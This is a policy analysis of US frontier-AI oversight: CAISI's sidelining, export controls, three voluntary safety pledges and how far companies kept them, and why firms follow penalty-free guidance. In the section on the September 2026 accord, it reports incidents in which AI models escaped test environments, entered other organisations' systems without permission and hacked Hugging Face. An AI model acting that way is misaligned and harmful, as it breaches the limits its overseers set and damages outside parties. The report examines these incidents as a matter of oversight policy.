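OpenAI complied and opened a preview to about 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI said only that, at the government's request, it was starting with partners "whose participation has been shared with the government" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not think the process was quite optimal. OpenAI then scheduled the full release for 9 July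 (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026).

OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it came less than two weeks after Commerce had taken a rival's best models off the market in one evening, and OpenAI must have known that it could receive a similar letter. The delay was short, and OpenAI had already been showing the model to officials for a month. Still, the arrangement is hard to call voluntary in the same sense as NIST's draft, which developers can ignore without expecting any response from the government.

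### How little say the evaluators had

The Commerce Department contains both BIS, which could restrict a model, and CAISI, which could test one. The department had said that CAISI would regularly work with BIS, but in June 2026 the testing seems to have had little effect on the restrictions.

Transformer attributes the decision on Fable and Mythos to a struggle for influence among people close to the President, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, and the centre seems to have tested it days before it went offline. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI was also only marginally involved in the decisions on GPT-5.6.

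After the controls began, CAISI tested both Fable's original safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", so the public learned of CAISI's view from the company it had tested. If the report is accurate, Commerce had restricted a model whose safeguards its own experts later rated highly. The two judgements don't strictly conflict, because strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap.

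In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In May, the Commerce Department had removed without explanation a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. On 30 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible, partly because developers could learn from it.

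The halt was either partial or, for some kinds of model, temporary. NIST's news page lists later assessments of Chinese models, including GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, but none of American frontier models from the same months. Publishing only the results for foreign models may suit an agency whose tasks include tracking international competition, but it leaves out the models that American customers mostly use.

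CAISI also lost two directors in about three months. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, left in April, four days after starting. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reported that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

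Fall took over and resigned in July, the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was to run the centre in the meantime. In August, Representative Khanna (2026) wrote to the department, citing reports that the White House had ousted both directors, and asked for its reasons. The department had publicly confirmed only Fall's resignation.

### Bills to strengthen federal testing

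No statute sets out CAISI's current responsibilities, so an administration can change or drop them without congressional approval. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write them into law. It would also raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that a House procedural rule allowed, and commission a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and have more powers. The House Science Committee considered the bill in the last week of June 2026.

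The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but it would not require developers to hand over models. The new budget would still be less than a quarter of AISI's. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Transformer that CAISI could then do its current work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted a more ambitious proposal, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would license and oversee private organisations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. CAISI would therefore have only indirect power over developers, through the auditors.

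As of July, the two sponsors had not introduced the draft. An early version would have overridden state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept, which left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Obernolte and Trahan have tried to pass parts of it separately, and the provisions on auditors could return now that the midterm elections are over.

Some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving CAISI from Commerce to the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's main task is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety. The Department of Energy also has national-security expertise and supercomputers. But moving CAISI would not by itself give its evaluators more influence over decisions. They were already part of Commerce when it sent the letter to Anthropic in June 2026, and the department still seems to have relied little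 on their work in making its decision.

Mandatory review would let the government test a model without the developer's consent. A bill to require such review failed in the Senate on 29 September 2026, the same day six companies signed the White House's voluntary accord.

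## Company pledges to governments and how they were kept

The accord of 29 September 2026 was companies' third major pledge to a government on frontier-model safety in just over three years. The White House obtained the first in July 2023, and 16 developers made the second at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed all three. Amazon and Microsoft signed the first two but not the accord.

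| | White House commitments (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | White House Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Seven American companies, later 16 | 16 developers from several continents | Six American companies |
| What they must do | Keep eight promises, among them to red-team models and publish reports | Publish a safety framework that sets limits on severe risk | Set up four layers of control and audit |
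| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody, though companies promised to report publicly on their own progress | An auditor that the company hires, and a committee of its board |
| What happens after a breach | No stated penalty | No stated penalty | No stated penalty |

### The White House commitments of 2023

The companies made eight promises:

1. to red-team their models, using both their own staff and outsiders
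2. to share information about dangers with each other and with governments
3. to protect unreleased model weights
4. to reward outsiders who report flaws
5. to help people identify AI-generated sound and images, for instance with watermarks
6. to report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how safe they are
7. to do research on risks to society, such as bias and threats to privacy
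8. to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The red-teaming promise was the most detailed. Companies would draw on independent experts and give "significant attention" to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; a model's use of tools, including control of physical systems; its ability to copy itself; and harms to society such as discrimination. They did not say how much testing they would do or what result would stop a release.

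Other promises were looser, and a breach of them would be hard to prove. Companies promised only to "work toward" sharing information, which a company could claim to have done after one meeting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) notes that the companies agreed only "generally" to empower their safety teams and protect children.

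The White House (2023) called the promises "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*. President Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, said the government would use every means it had, but Michigan Public (2023) reported that there was no exact plan for making companies keep their promises. When President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, the promises stayed in place, but there was still no one assigned to check them.

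### How 16 companies scored

Wang and colleagues scored each company themselves on 30 indicators, using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. Three indicators concerned red-teaming: whether staff did it, whether outsiders did it, and whether it covered all the promised risk areas. A company earned a point if its own documents, without press reports or leaks, were enough to show that it had done what the indicator described.

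Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people awarding points at random, at the rate the companies earned them, would agree about half the time. Small gaps between companies therefore mean little, including OpenAI's lead over Anthropic, which was a single indicator worth 3.3 percentage points.

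The companies' mean score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only in July 2024, five months before the cut-off. Average scores varied even more across the eight promises than across companies.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other marks of origin | 92% |
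| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outside reports of flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The watermarking figure is inflated because half the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and most of those companies got the points by default. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any pledge.

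The paper gives two figures for weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body. The difference comes entirely from three points for Palantir, a data-analysis company. The detailed score table gives Palantir all three points for weight security, but the introduction lists it among 11 companies that scored zero, and according to the body, no company got full marks. The lower figure fits these statements better, though weight security came last under both.

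Seven companies showed that their own staff had red-teamed their models, and eight showed that outsiders had. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed testing across all the promised risk areas. Six companies (Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce) showed no evidence of red-teaming. Adobe and Salesforce mostly sell software for office and creative work, so they had less reason than OpenAI to test whether their models could help users with weapons, but the pledge they signed had the same terms for every company.

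All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which also helps market them, but only five published safety evaluations. Although every company belonged to a consortium run by the government's AI Safety Institute, only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed testing agreements with the institute.

### What a low score means

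A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but a company may have acted without publishing any. Only the sixth promise was to report publicly. A company could have had an excellent programme for catching employees who steal model weights and kept it secret because publishing the details could help thieves. The 17% for weight security is therefore the weakest evidence of a broken promise in the table.

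Secrecy explains less of the low scores on rewards for reporting flaws, because companies that offer such rewards want people to know about them. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero. Salesforce said its existing programme fulfilled the pledge, but it got no point because it had not said whether the programme covered its AI systems.

The method can also err in a company's favour. The evidence came from the companies themselves, and nobody inspected their work. Where the wording was vague, the researchers gave credit for any constructive step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

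The total also weights every indicator equally. Red-teaming accounts for three points out of 30, so a company could do none of it and still score 90%. For a reader who mainly cares about dangerous capabilities, the red-teaming scores are more useful than the ranking.

MIT Technology Review had reached similar conclusions in July 2024 by asking the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and spending on safety research, but less of information sharing and public reporting.

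### The Seoul commitments and the race to publish frameworks

Britain and South Korea hosted the Seoul summit. The signatories included Zhipu.ai from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France and Samsung from South Korea. The companies repeated much of the White House pledge, including red-teaming, and added a promise that each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

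In its framework, a company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below them. If it could not, it would not develop or deploy the model. This promise is stronger than any in the White House pledge, but each company sets its own thresholds, so one that set them very high could release almost anything without breaking the promise. Companies could also withhold details if disclosing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

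This promise was unusually easy to check because it had a deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the Seoul summit opened. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, within days of the Paris summit. xAI published a draft that month and said it would revise it within three months, but did not publish the final version until August.

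By the end of 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks, though not all were original signatories. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%. Almost none of the frameworks stated in numbers how much risk the company would tolerate, or the capability level at which it would pause development.

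In Seoul, companies promised to publish a framework with certain contents, not to match the standards of the nuclear or aviation industries, so these scores don't mean that they kept only a third of what they promised. But the missing numbers are relevant to that promise, because if a company doesn't say how much risk is too much, outsiders can't tell when it has crossed its own threshold.

The *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, covers companies' actions as well as their written statements. For the December 2025 edition, FLI collected public evidence and survey answers on 35 indicators, ranging from safety tests to whistleblower protection. A panel of eight outside experts graded eight companies from A to F.

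| Company | Overall grade | Signed in Seoul? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes (Google) |
| xAI | D | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) | D | Yes |
| Meta | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | No |

No company did better than a D on preparing for models that humans might be unable to control. The grades depend on the panel's judgement, and FLI chose both the panel and the questions, so the order of the companies is more informative than the letter grades. The same three companies led here as in the White House scores. But half the signatories in the table did about as badly as the two companies that had promised nothing in Seoul.

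### Two system cards, one late and one missing

Averages can hide how a company behaves when a promise conflicts with a launch date. Two such cases from the spring of 2025 are well documented.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it its most intelligent model, but published no model card that day. It told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had already red-teamed the model, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. But within days, anyone could use the model free of charge. Google published a short card on 16 April. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

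OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company would not publish one, because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

OpenAI's explanation is the better of the two. The July 2023 version of the White House pledge, which OpenAI had signed, mostly covered only models beyond the industry's frontier (Claims Journal, 2023), and OpenAI already had stronger models than GPT-4.1. It could therefore leave out the card without clearly breaking the pledge, although its customers would have found one useful.

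Google's explanation is harder to accept. Labeling a model experimental doesn't make it less dangerous, and the public was already using this one. If the label justified a delay, a company could postpone any model card indefinitely. Google did eventually publish the card, and three weeks is a modest delay if the tests came before the launch, but until then nobody outside the company could tell whether they had.

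### The accord of September 2026

Both earlier pledges mainly concerned how people might misuse a model. By 2026 companies also had to worry about what their models did without being told to. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI reported models that reached beyond their test environments.

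On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months before one of its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the best-known of these incidents. Duball adds that, according to emails the newspaper had seen, OpenAI's executives had called for faster testing, and the testing was never done with the appropriate security checks. By then, OpenAI had been promising for three years to red-team its models.

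The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that the "super intelligence" in its name is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the accord's four layers of control. In December the companies met the President's AI task force and agreed on dates for each layer.

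| Layer | What the company does | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and keeps them from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assesses whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
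| Independent board committee | Receives reports from all the others and sees that problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The signatories in September were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, lists SpaceX instead of xAI. The group had not changed, but SpaceX had taken over xAI in February 2026, and the White House now uses the parent company's name.

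Banks and other large companies have long used a similar arrangement for their accounts. One group of employees does the work, another checks it, an outside auditor checks both, and all three report to the board. The arrangement suits the problem of models that escape from tests, because a company needs to notice such a failure quickly and make sure somebody acts on it. It also gives the auditor something definite to examine, because checking whether a company detects and reports failures is easier than establishing whether a model is safe.

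The accord does less for disclosure than either earlier pledge because none of the four layers includes a promise to publish anything. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the public may never learn the findings. The four layers also don't mention red-teaming, though a company could hardly show that its controls worked without someone trying to defeat them.

### "Morally binding"

President Trump's phrase for the accord has no legal meaning, although other laws can sometimes penalize companies for breaking public promises. In defending the accord, he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, yet the accord's third layer depends on outsiders doing so.

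The administration presented the voluntary nature of the commitment as a strength. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, also considered the commitment a positive step in many ways, though questions remained. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

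The companies wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start". They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that in October the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". After the export controls of June 2026, a company might take such a warning seriously even with no penalty attached.

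### What nobody has defined about the auditors

The accord's third layer is its main advance on the earlier pledges, which involved no auditor, but it is also the least finished. Desai points out in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

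Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, and would probably gain business if the companies adopted the stricter standards the article recommends. But the gap is real, because the accord as written lets a developer have its controls assessed by the firm that designed them. The developer could also limit the audit to the controls it considered strongest, and customers might then mistake a narrow finding for approval of the whole model.

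Qualifications are a harder problem because the job needs two kinds of skill. An accounting firm knows how to test whether a company follows its own procedures, but may not know how a model behaves under attack. A research group that evaluates models may have the opposite weakness. The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", so a company can choose whichever is less likely to find its problems.

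Companies must hire an auditor by 31 December but need not have minimum standards until 31 January, so the auditor may have little to audit against for the first month. The board committees also aim to review compliance by 31 January, when the standards may have only just been adopted. Each company apparently writes its own minimum standards, so a company with low ones could pass its audit easily.

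The dates are still useful because by early January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. The Seoul deadline similarly got companies to produce a document on time, though it did little to improve its quality.

### What the companies would have done anyway

OpenAI may have scored 83% because its pledge led it to do a great deal, or because it pledged to do what it was already doing. We cannot tell which from the scores, because nobody recorded what each company did before it signed.

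There is good evidence that some of the promised work was under way before the pledge. OpenAI had paid more than 50 outside experts to attack GPT-4 and described their work in March 2023, four months before the White House pledge. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* records that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, five days after the announcement. They had probably been planning it already, perhaps with the pledge in mind, because four large companies rarely create an organisation in five days. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said at the time that the company would go further than the pledge and support licensing for highly capable models.

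The gap between early and late signatories also suggests that signing didn't cause most of the good behaviour. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so the first group's two extra months can't account for much of the difference. If signing had been the main cause, the two groups' scores should have been closer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better.

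Scores were also high for promises that cost little to keep, such as publishing a model's capabilities, and low for those that required paying outsiders to find flaws. This is roughly what one would expect if companies had mostly followed their own interests, but it isn't conclusive, because some of the expensive work is also what companies have most reason to keep secret.

The evidence that a pledge changed what companies did is strongest for the Seoul frameworks. Five companies that had no framework all published one in the same February, just as a deadline arrived. Coincidence is an unlikely explanation, and customers were not demanding such documents that month. Some of these companies might have written one eventually, but the pledge very probably made them do it sooner. It may also have given them a reason to include an explicit threshold.

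The White House pledge may have made it easier for companies to share information. Rival companies that exchange information can violate antitrust law, which forbids some kinds of cooperation. GovAI thought the government's endorsement might ease that worry. If it did, the pledge allowed some exchanges that companies wanted but would otherwise have avoided. Outsiders cannot count these exchanges because they are private.

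A pledge can also do harm if it replaces something stronger, because a government that has just announced one may feel less pressure to pass a law, and the public may assume that someone is checking. The 2023 pledge doesn't seem to have delayed action, since the Biden administration followed it with an executive order within months. The 2026 accord came from a President who opposed new federal legislation, and a bill for mandatory testing failed in the Senate the same day. It isn't clear that the bill would have passed without the accord.

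Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing a pledge, listing what they did to keep each promise and what they changed as a result. Such a report would make the next assessment easier. For the accord, it would be due at the end of March 2027, but the companies have not promised to write one.

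## Why companies follow or ignore guidance that carries no penalty

The companies that signed the White House pledge in 2023 mostly kept the promises that cost them little. A simple model of compliance predicts this. A company complies with a rule when

c ≤ pF + R

Here c is the cost of complying, p is the chance that someone catches and penalises a breach, F is the size of the penalty, and R is the value of the reputation, customers and good relations that the company keeps by complying.

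Voluntary guidance carries no penalty, so whether a company follows it depends on the commercial benefit. Publishing a model's best test scores attracts customers, but few customers will ask how long outside testers spent attacking the model, so companies have little commercial reason to disclose it.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of $20 billion and would spend $30 million on the testing and reporting a rule requires. If it doesn't comply, it has a one in ten chance of being caught and penalised. If we leave out R, its choice depends on the penalty.

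| Penalty | F | Expected penalty, pF | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (guidance) | $0 | $0 | Ignore the rule |
| One fixed penalty | $1 million | $100,000 | Ignore the rule |
| 3% of turnover | $600 million | $60 million | Comply |

The $1 million penalty would not deter the company even if the regulator caught every breach, because ignoring the rule would still save it $29 million. With a penalty of 3% of turnover, complying is cheaper if the chance of being caught is above 5%.

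The table treats a breach as a single event, but a law may penalise each violation separately. If each violation carried a one in ten chance of a $1 million penalty, the expected total would reach $30 million after 300 violations. Penalties can also escalate with repeated violations, as in the civil penalties tied to global revenue that Anthropic proposed in June 2026, reported by Quartz (2026).

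The model leaves out other things too. A regulator may hesitate to impose a very large penalty, so raising F can lower p. An investigation is expensive even for a company that did nothing wrong. Executives who decide to skip a test don't usually pay the fine themselves. And c may be lower than it looks, because red-teaming finds some flaws that the company would want to fix anyway.

### How competition changes the choice

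A developer also has to consider what its rivals will do. In this invented game, two developers, A and B, each decide whether to test a model thoroughly or skip the tests and release it sooner. The first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A skips** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by skipping and 3 by testing. If B skips, A gets 2 by skipping and 1 by testing. A therefore gets one more point by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both skip and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had tested.

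If skipping brings an expected penalty of 1.5, the payoff from skipping falls to 2.5 when the other developer tests and 0.5 when it doesn't, compared with 3 and 1 for testing. Testing is then the better choice whatever the other developer does, as it would be with any expected penalty above 1. Both developers test, neither is penalized, and each is better off than it was without the rule. A company can therefore sincerely want a law that requires it to test and still be unwilling to test alone.

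Developers that face the same choice repeatedly can have a reason to test even without a law. Suppose each developer tests until the other skips, and then skips for good. Skipping first gains a developer one point now but loses it one point in every later round, so neither gains overall by skipping if the chance of a further round is always at least one half. But each developer has to be able to see whether the other tested, which is a good reason to publish test results. The arrangement can also collapse if a new competitor skips, or if one developer thinks it is about to win the race outright.

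Concern for their reputation may lead companies to follow guidance that carries no penalty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, according to Amodei. If a developer loses more by missing out on recruits than it gains by skipping red-teaming, it will test without any law. This is one chief executive's recollection, though, and Amodei concedes that commercial competition also drives a "very real" race to the bottom.

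### Why firms obey guidance in other fields

Nicholas Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) is a study of why firms follow official advice that they could legally ignore. Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, interviewed 135 people in 2016 and 2017, most of them for 60 to 90 minutes. Their expertise covered eight areas of federal regulation, including medicines, pollution, banking and aviation. Almost half worked in industry and about a quarter were agency officials. Parrillo found them by asking each expert to suggest others. This approach is good for learning why firms comply but can't establish how often they do.

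Parrillo found that the pressure to follow guidance was often overwhelming but far from universal. It was strongest where firms needed an agency's approval, faced regular inspections, employed compliance staff, or risked serious enforcement.

An agency has the most obvious leverage when a company needs its approval. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts its evidence, and the studies can cost $100 million or more. A former senior official gave Parrillo two rules for winning approval: find out what the FDA wants, then "do it and don't argue". Pesticide makers are just as obedient while they wait for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register a product. Once they have the registration, which is hard to cancel, they can politely decline the agency's requests.

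Much of a regulator's leverage comes from its ability to delay a company. A carmaker can't ship a new model until the EPA certifies its emissions, and a year's wait could put it behind a competitor. A paper mill also needs a permit, but its old one stays in force while the EPA considers the renewal, so the mill can keep operating while it argues.

Banks follow guidance largely because examiners keep coming back. The rules are so complicated that every bank will break some of them, and when one does, it wants the examiners to assume it made an honest mistake. In one case, an examiner criticised a bank by citing the examiner's own article in a Federal Reserve magazine, and the bank chose not to fight. But one interviewee thought that while a bank wouldn't antagonise its regulator over a line of business worth $10 million or $20 million, it might over one worth $100 million.

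Many firms also employ people whose job is to keep the agency satisfied. Many of these employees aren't lawyers and care little whether an instruction comes from a regulation or a bulletin, so they may follow guidance that the firm's lawyers would have been willing to challenge.

An executive at a drug company described multiplying the probability of enforcement by the damage it would do to the business, much as in the model above. Fines were often small relative to revenue, and firms had more reason to fear sanctions that could put them out of business, such as exclusion from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans.

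Parrillo also reviews research on how share prices react to news of misconduct. When a company has harmed its customers or investors, its shares fall by much more than the penalties can explain, and in accounting fraud cases the drop was seven times as large. When the victims are outsiders, as with most pollution, the drop roughly matches the penalties and compensation, so bad publicity by itself seems to cost the company little.

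This is discouraging for guidance on misuse, because the victim, such as a hospital that a gang attacks with a model's help, may not be the developer's customer. If AI companies resemble polluters in this respect, R will be small for many of the dangers that NIST's draft addresses. It should be larger for flaws that hurt a company's own users, such as one that leaks their data.

### How NIST compares with the FDA

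NIST has almost none of the leverage that Parrillo describes.

| Source of pressure | FDA and drug companies | NIST and model developers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Required for new drugs | None |
| Inspection | Continuing checks on manufacturing | None; CAISI tests models only by agreement |
| Staff who answer to the agency's wishes | Large regulatory affairs departments | Safety teams, which have no regulator to satisfy at NIST |
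| Enforcement | Warning letters and court action | None |

The FDA's guidance also explains how to comply with a statute that already binds drug companies. NIST's draft doesn't interpret a legal duty, so a developer that ignores it doesn't risk misreading one.

NIST may most resemble the agencies whose guidance firms often ignore. Parrillo includes in this group the workplace safety agency, for most employers, and the Federal Trade Commission in its consumer protection work. A lawyer told Parrillo that people often say the workplace safety agency has enough inspectors to visit each employer once in 70 years. The same lawyer thought the EPA's pesticide office had even less enforcement capacity for its size, yet pesticide makers stayed on close terms with it because they needed its approval. Giving NIST more inspectors might therefore do less to make companies follow its guidance than giving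 it the power to approve models.

NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. A developer might follow NIST's advice to stay on good terms with the department. But Commerce didn't publicly connect the controls or their removal to NIST's draft, so following the draft might not win the department's favour.

### The chemical industry's experiment

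AI companies' pledges have a close precedent in Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry began in October 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public blamed the whole industry. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with an unfavourable opinion of the chemical industry rose from 40% to 58%.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The industry's trade association required all of its members, about 180 companies that produced most of the country's chemicals, to accept ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to keep reducing waste but not by how much, so a company could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year,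 and nobody outside had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

Scholars disagreed about whether voluntary codes could work without sanctions. Jennifer Nash and John Ehrenfeld argued that people overstate the need for sanctions, because companies can shame each other, adopt new values and share better methods. Many economists expected heavy polluters to join so they could hide among cleaner companies, and members to adopt the codes without changing their practices.

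King and Lenox tested these predictions by comparing members' environmental performance with that of chemical companies outside the programme. They found no evidence that members improved faster, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. They concluded that effective self-regulation is "difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions".

Companies chose whether to join the association, so the comparison may partly reflect other differences between members and non-members. Non-members could also have copied the published codes, which would hide some of the programme's benefit. Lenox later told a student newspaper that the industry as a whole was getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency (The Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Membership doesn't seem to have been the reason for the improvement.

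The nuclear industry had a stronger arrangement than Responsible Care. Its association twice gave the federal regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The chemical industry made Responsible Care stricter, and by 2002 had replaced its codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King's later summary, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), lists impartial checks among the features of effective programmes, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

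The White House accord of September 2026 improves on the original Responsible Care in one way, by requiring companies to hire an outside auditor or evaluator. But the auditor or evaluator reports to the company's board, whereas the nuclear association could go to a regulator with the power to close a plant.

### The case for voluntary measures

Voluntary measures are quicker than laws. Amodei first called for slower development in September, and six companies signed the accord 17 days later. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that eleven weeks after the call, there were no new laws.

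Voluntary measures are also easier to revise when the science changes. In October 2026 David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council on science and technology, attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would treat models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as frontier models. That is a tenth of the threshold the Commerce Department proposed for its reporting rule in 2024. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more companies that are far from the frontier. Congress could avoid this by letting an agency update the threshold.

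Some of the science that a binding rule needs doesn't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a regulatory framework proposed by OpenAI and found that most of what would make it work, including measurement methods and institutions to assess models, still had to be built. A law that required a poor test might keep that test in use for years.

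Companies may also disclose problems more openly when doing so can't lead to a fine. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* calls for stronger incentives to report incidents voluntarily, even where a legal duty exists, because companies may doubt whether the duty covers a particular case. But binding law can encourage openness too. Since 1995, the EPA has offered lower penalties to companies that find and report their own violations. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short, whose study Parrillo cites, found that companies that reported their own air pollution violations later faced fewer inspections. Those that adopted internal audits also had better environmental records than similar companies.

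Voluntary guidance leaves companies free to find a better method, but they can lose this freedom once an agency has real power over them. Parrillo found that officials often refuse exceptions because competitors complain or ask for the same treatment. If NIST gained the power to approve models, developers would probably follow its 20 practices closely, including any that had become outdated.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

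Amodei, whose company Anthropic has signed every major pledge, now argues that pledges are not enough. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that mainly required disclosure. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks had clearly arrived and wanted rules requiring technical tests, like those for aircraft. In its framework that month, Anthropic called transparency alone "not sufficient for advanced AI".

In November Amodei published an early outline of possible legislation on frontier AI. As VandeHei and Allen summarise it, Congress would require:

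- risk assessments and independent audits
- outside evaluators embedded in the companies
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one.

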